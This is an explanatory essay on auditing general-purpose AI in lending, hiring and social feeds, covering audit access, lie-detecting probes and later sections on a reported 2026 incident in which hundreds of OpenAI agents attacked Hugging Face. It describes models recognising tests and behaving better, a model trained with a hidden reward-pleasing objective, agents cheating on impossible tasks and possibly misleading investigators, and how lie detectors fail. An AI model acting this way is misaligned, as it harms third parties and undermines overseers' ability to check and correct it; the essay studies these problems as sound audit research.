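A remedy for bias that works in a simple test may not work in a realistic one. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) confirmed that instructing models not to be biased could remove differences between groups in simple hiring tests. When they added realistic details, such as the company's name and culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates, gaps of up to 12 percentage points in interview rates appeared, now in favour of Black and female candidates. When the models inferred race or sex from subtle clues such as the candidate's college, their written reasoning showed no sign of the resulting bias.

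An auditor can avoid this mistake by testing the exact prompt that the employer uses. But the result applies only to that prompt, so it is out of date as soon as a manager adds a sentence about company culture. The remedy in the mortgage study may not survive such a change either, since the hiring remedy did not.

Parts that pass their own tests can also fail together. Suppose one model extracts an applicant's debts from her file and leaves the debt field blank if a page is missing. A second program treats a blank field as zero and calculates how much she can afford to borrow. Both work as designed, but together they treat an applicant with a missing page as if she had no debts. Testing the whole chain would reveal this only if the test files included one with a missing page.

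Agents multiply the number of cases an audit must cover. An agent that makes ten choices in a row, with four options each, can take 4¹⁰, or about a million, different paths. Each action may also change what the agent encounters next. If it closes the wrong account, it alters the records its later decisions depend on, whereas a bad summary does no harm until somebody uses it.

Limits on an agent's permissions help here more than further tests of its judgment. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $500 and allows at most 20 payments a day, the agent can't pay out more than $10,000 a day. An auditor can test those limits as she would any narrow system. According to National Law Review, the OCC's framework encourages controls of this kind because an agent may do harm while working normally in a technical sense. But such limits cap only the damage that somebody anticipated. A payment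 limit, for example, would not prevent an agent from giving 5,000 customers the wrong interest rate.

A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars had software that detected laboratory emissions tests and reduced pollution only then. Measurements on the road helped to expose it in 2015. A language model could show such a difference without anyone having programmed it, because test questions often look different from real ones. If a model fails once in 1,000 real cases but behaves perfectly in the nine out of ten tests that it recognises, the audit will show one failure in 10,000. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct that figure.

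A model confined to one use is less likely to detect that it is being tested, though it still might. Test files for a mortgage model can be exact copies of real ones. Testing an agent can require a simulation of a bank's whole computer system, with its staff, messages and money, which is much harder to fake, so the agent is more likely to detect the test. Checking a random sample of real cases avoids this problem, but only after customers have been exposed to the risk.

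Testing a model for one specific use therefore works best when the model produces a limited set of answers from standard documents and a person can still reverse the decision. It works much less well for an assistant that answers whatever staff ask, or for an agent with wide permissions. A bank would most want a general system for these last two uses, since a cheaper narrow system could often do a single fixed task.

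### Feeds built like language models

Recommendation systems are moving towards the designs of language models, but this doesn't always make them general. In January 2026 X released code for a new ranking system based on a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. X's engineers adapted the design from Grok-1, a language model from its sister company xAI. The system uses the sequence of a user's past actions to predict whether she will like, reply to or share a post, much as a language model uses the text so far to predict what comes next. It then turns these predictions into a score in the same way as Twitter's older algorithm did.

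X's ranking system is still narrow by the test that Rystrøm and colleagues use, because X trained it directly to rank posts. Auditors can still compare its feed with a chronological one, and X can still measure whether people responded as predicted. In 2025, Google researchers described a system for YouTube that uses a language model trained first on general text and then to recommend videos. The same test would count this system as general-purpose, although it has only one job.

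Other companies have moved in the same direction. Meta researchers reported in 2024 that they had deployed recommenders of a related design, with up to 1.5 trillion parameters. In 2025 Netflix described a shared model meant to support recommendations that many specialised models had handled separately. One update to a shared model can affect many rows of the homepage, so an auditor who has tested one row can't assume that the others stayed the same.

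Outside auditors now learn less from reading the code. In 2023 Twitter published the weights on different kinds of engagement, and its algorithm relied on many features that engineers had chosen by hand, such as facts about the author of a post. X says it has eliminated every hand-engineered feature from the new system. The trained model's parameters replace them, and nobody can read those as rules. The January release also left out the values of the engagement weights, so a reader could see that the score depends on likes and replies, but not how much a reply counts compared with a like. In the earlier toy example, changing that relative weight alone moved the angry post from first place to last.

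Bots still work because they need only the posts that X shows them, but they may have to imitate people more carefully. If the ranking depends on a long sequence of actions, an account with two days of activity is probably a poor stand-in for someone who has used X for ten years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had their YouTube bots first copy a real user's history. That method is better suited to such a system, provided that volunteers will share enough of their history.

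Letting users write their own instructions would be a larger change. In September 2025, Elon Musk said that X users would soon be able to adjust their feeds by asking Grok. One user might ask for fewer political arguments, and another for rent news from people she disagrees with. An auditor would then have to check whether the software did what each user asked, which she could not do by comparing average feeds.

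## What would auditors of general systems need?

An auditor can test whether a bank's lending assistant treats men and women alike by submitting applications and counting the approvals. This requires only black-box access, which shows her the model's inputs and outputs. To find out whether an agent is hiding something, she may also want white-box access, which shows her the model's internal calculations. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026), usually a company's own teams have white-box access, outside auditors it trusts get an intermediate level of access, and independent researchers and users get black-box access.

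### The case for looking inside

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only ask a model questions has to guess how it would answer the ones she didn't ask. If she has the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, she can search systematically for inputs that make it fail. She can also retrain it briefly to see whether it still has an ability it normally doesn't show. Casper and colleagues also wanted auditors to see documentation, training data and the company's own test results.

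A 2025 experiment supports them. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective of pleasing the software that rates answers during training, even when users would not want the result. They asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the objective, and the team that could only question the model did not.

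That is one failure by one team, and the winners had both the model's weights and its training data. The training data included invented documents about the rating software's quirks, so a team could learn a lot from them without examining the model. The experiment therefore supports giving auditors more than outputs, but it is weaker evidence for giving them weights in particular. Avi Parrack and colleagues later found that lie detectors with white-box access did only slightly better than those without it.

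### Why companies refuse

Companies object that giving auditors access would expose trade secrets and personal data and make their models easier to attack. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) notes that even people with ordinary black-box access have worked out features of a model, extracted training data and trained other models on its answers. Weights are even more sensitive because a company can't take back a stolen copy.

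Outside evaluators may also carry what they learn to a competitor. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, measures under discussion in October 2026 included having a company's employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two AI companies at once. One person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as intellectual property can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. For instance, how a company rewards its model in training is valuable to a rival, but it is also one of the first things an auditor would ask about if the model cheats.

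### How much access is enough?

Goyal and colleagues measured how much an auditor gains from greater access to a model. They varied how far into the model the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a small neural network, called a probe, which they trained on cases where they knew the right answer. They used the probe's size to represent computing power.

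| Audit | Models audited | What the probe had to work out | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 1,650 small classifiers | How far apart the average predictions for two groups are | 4 to 100 queries per estimate |
| Manipulation | 1,500 small classifiers | Whether the reported answer belongs to the query or to a different input | 1 to 1,400 queries per model |
| Lies | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters | Whether a reply is a lie | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |

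In the fairness audit, data and computing power mattered more than access to the model's internals. Larger probes reduced the average error in the estimated gap by 2 to 10 percentage points, and more queries reduced it by 4 to 10 points when the probe was reasonably large. Internal access reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. As with approval ratios, chance can distort the gap when the sample is small, and seeing the model's internal calculations doesn't make the sample more representative.

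The manipulation audit gave the opposite result. Suppose an auditor asks how a lender's model treats a certain applicant, and the lender sends back the model's answer for a similar applicant whom it approved. The auditor can't tell from the word "approve" that the applicants were switched. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by its AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. With only the model's final prediction, the probe scored about 0.5 however much data and computing power it had. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average, and the internal layer nearest the output added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it still held information about which applicant the model had processed.

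Access made the difference here, but these gains bring the average only to about 0.69, which is far from reliable. The test also assumes that a lender willing to swap the answers would still hand over the genuine internal data that went with them. Goyal and colleagues think faking several layers would be harder than faking one answer, but they did not test this.

For lies, nearly all the benefit of access came from the first hidden layer the probe could see, the one nearest the output. It added 0.13 on average, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. The average scores were roughly:

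| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with access to one layer of a model and 100 transcripts would do slightly better than one with 3,000 transcripts and no access to the layers. How much data it takes to replace that access depends on the model. Using only the text of the replies, the probe scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, where extra data could make up for the missing layers. A rule based on tests of Gemma might give auditors of Mistral too little access.

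These scores are for the type of lie the researchers trained the probe on, in which the model was instructed to deceive. On other types, the average score of a probe with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When the lie consisted of choosing a different answer from the one the model gives under neutral conditions, the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. More transcripts often made these results slightly worse, possibly because the probe had learned details specific to the first type of lie.

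Suppose 100 of an agent's 10,000 replies are lies, and an auditor wants to catch 90 of them. If a probe's outputs for lies and for honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, she would have to check about 310 replies using one that scores 0.99. Using one that scores 0.67, she would have to check about 7,500, which is not much less work than reading all 10,000.

The study has other limits. The classifiers in the first two audits were trained on artificial data and had five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters each. The trade-off charts show the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probes' performance. On the other hand, a better method might achieve more with the same resources. A real auditor also has no set of the system's replies already labeled as lies.

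In this study, "access" means reading a model's internal calculations as it answers, so the results don't refute Casper and colleagues. Nobody retrained the language models or searched their training data, as the winning teams in the 2025 experiment could. But the study suggests a compromise for some audits. A company that won't hand over its weights could let an auditor read one layer, or allow many more queries if the audit only tests for fairness.

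### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report the only outside investigation of the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them worked for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the third for Redwood Research, a safety research organisation. OpenAI had planned to host them on site for two days, but invited them back twice, for a total of six days.

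The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. The questions covered what the agents did, how they reasoned and whether they concealed anything. The questions did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether the company's planned remedies were adequate. The investigators could therefore explain much of the attack, but not establish whether OpenAI could prevent another.

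The investigators also couldn't query the main model involved. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. Many of the agents had received tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and the investigators think this drove the agents to look for ways to cheat. Deactivating the model may have been a sensible precaution, but it prevented the obvious experiment of giving the same model only solvable tasks to see whether it still cheated.

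In other respects the access was generous. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and nine of its researchers answered questions at some length. But the three investigators would each have had to read about 72 transcripts a day for six days, and many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). So they had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't trust its reading, because they had caught several errors, expected that they had missed others, and couldn't rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

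OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30, down from more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators write that the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They stand by their findings, but say they worried that the report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some decisions about drafting and redaction. Even an honest auditor will have this problem if she needs the company's permission to return.

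Six days is also short by the standards for ordinary model tests. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of serious risks.

### Who may look inside now

After the attack, the large AI companies promised to let outsiders work on their premises as embedded evaluators. The table compares these promises with other arrangements as they stood in late 2026.

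| Arrangement | Who audits | Access | Who can act on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's assessments | Four organisations that OpenAI chose | Selected models, data and staff, on different terms for each | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluation | Faculty, a business owned by the consultancy Accenture | Comparable to an employee's, with details still open | Anthropic |
| White House accord | Independent reviewers | Not specified | The companies that signed |
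| EU duties for credit scoring, from December 2027 | The system's provider | Full, since it is the provider's own system | The provider and national authorities |

OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the firms may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, depending on the evaluation. Apollo, whose terms are the most detailed, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. That is roughly 500 working days in total, compared with 18 for the Hugging Face investigators. Among other claims, Apollo will check that training did not reward models for secretly working against their developers. Kim and colleagues would call this assurance, because it examines how people built a system as well as what the system does.

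thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* sets out Apollo's terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the gap affects its conclusions. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

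This still falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) points out that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. This initial work also focuses on training and on internal use at OpenAI, so it will reveal little about the new uses that customers find after release. Vadlamani and colleagues give such uses as a reason to keep auditing systems once they are on the market.

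Anthropic promises broader access but has a closer financial relationship with its first evaluator. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators can follow a model through training and speak directly to employees, but that no standards yet exist for what they may see or how they should report it. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, although it says that in the long term the money should come from governments or a common fund. More than 100 researchers signed a letter asking that evaluators have no other significant business with the AI companies and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Even a fixed fee gives an evaluator some reason to be lenient if it hopes to have its contract renewed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with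 before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

In September, President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary White House accord. It provides for independent reviews but doesn't specify how to conduct them, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*. The government has a separate framework for its own voluntary reviews of advanced models, but officials told companies in August that they would not publish it, Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports. Outsiders therefore can't check whether a review followed the framework.

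Laws could give auditors firmer rights, but few apply yet. Illinois's annual audits do not begin until 2028. In September 2026 California's governor approved a law on companion chatbots for children, which Goyal and colleagues cite as part of a trend towards compulsory audits and assessments. A bill introduced in Congress in July would require audits of the companies that build the most advanced models. California's existing safety law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, because it defines reportable incidents narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. The state's attorney general still sued the company in November, describing the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can order a company to hand over documents, which no evaluator can do under the voluntary schemes.

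The EU's AI Act treats AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, including those built on a language model. Providers will have to manage risks, keep technical documentation and log what the system does, but the EU has postponed these duties until December 2027. Verma and colleagues describe notified bodies, independent organisations that member states appoint to check high-risk systems before they go on the market, but the act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do this check themselves. A bank that builds such a system on a language model will have to show the authorities its documentation on request, but no outsider will have to test the system before the bank uses it.
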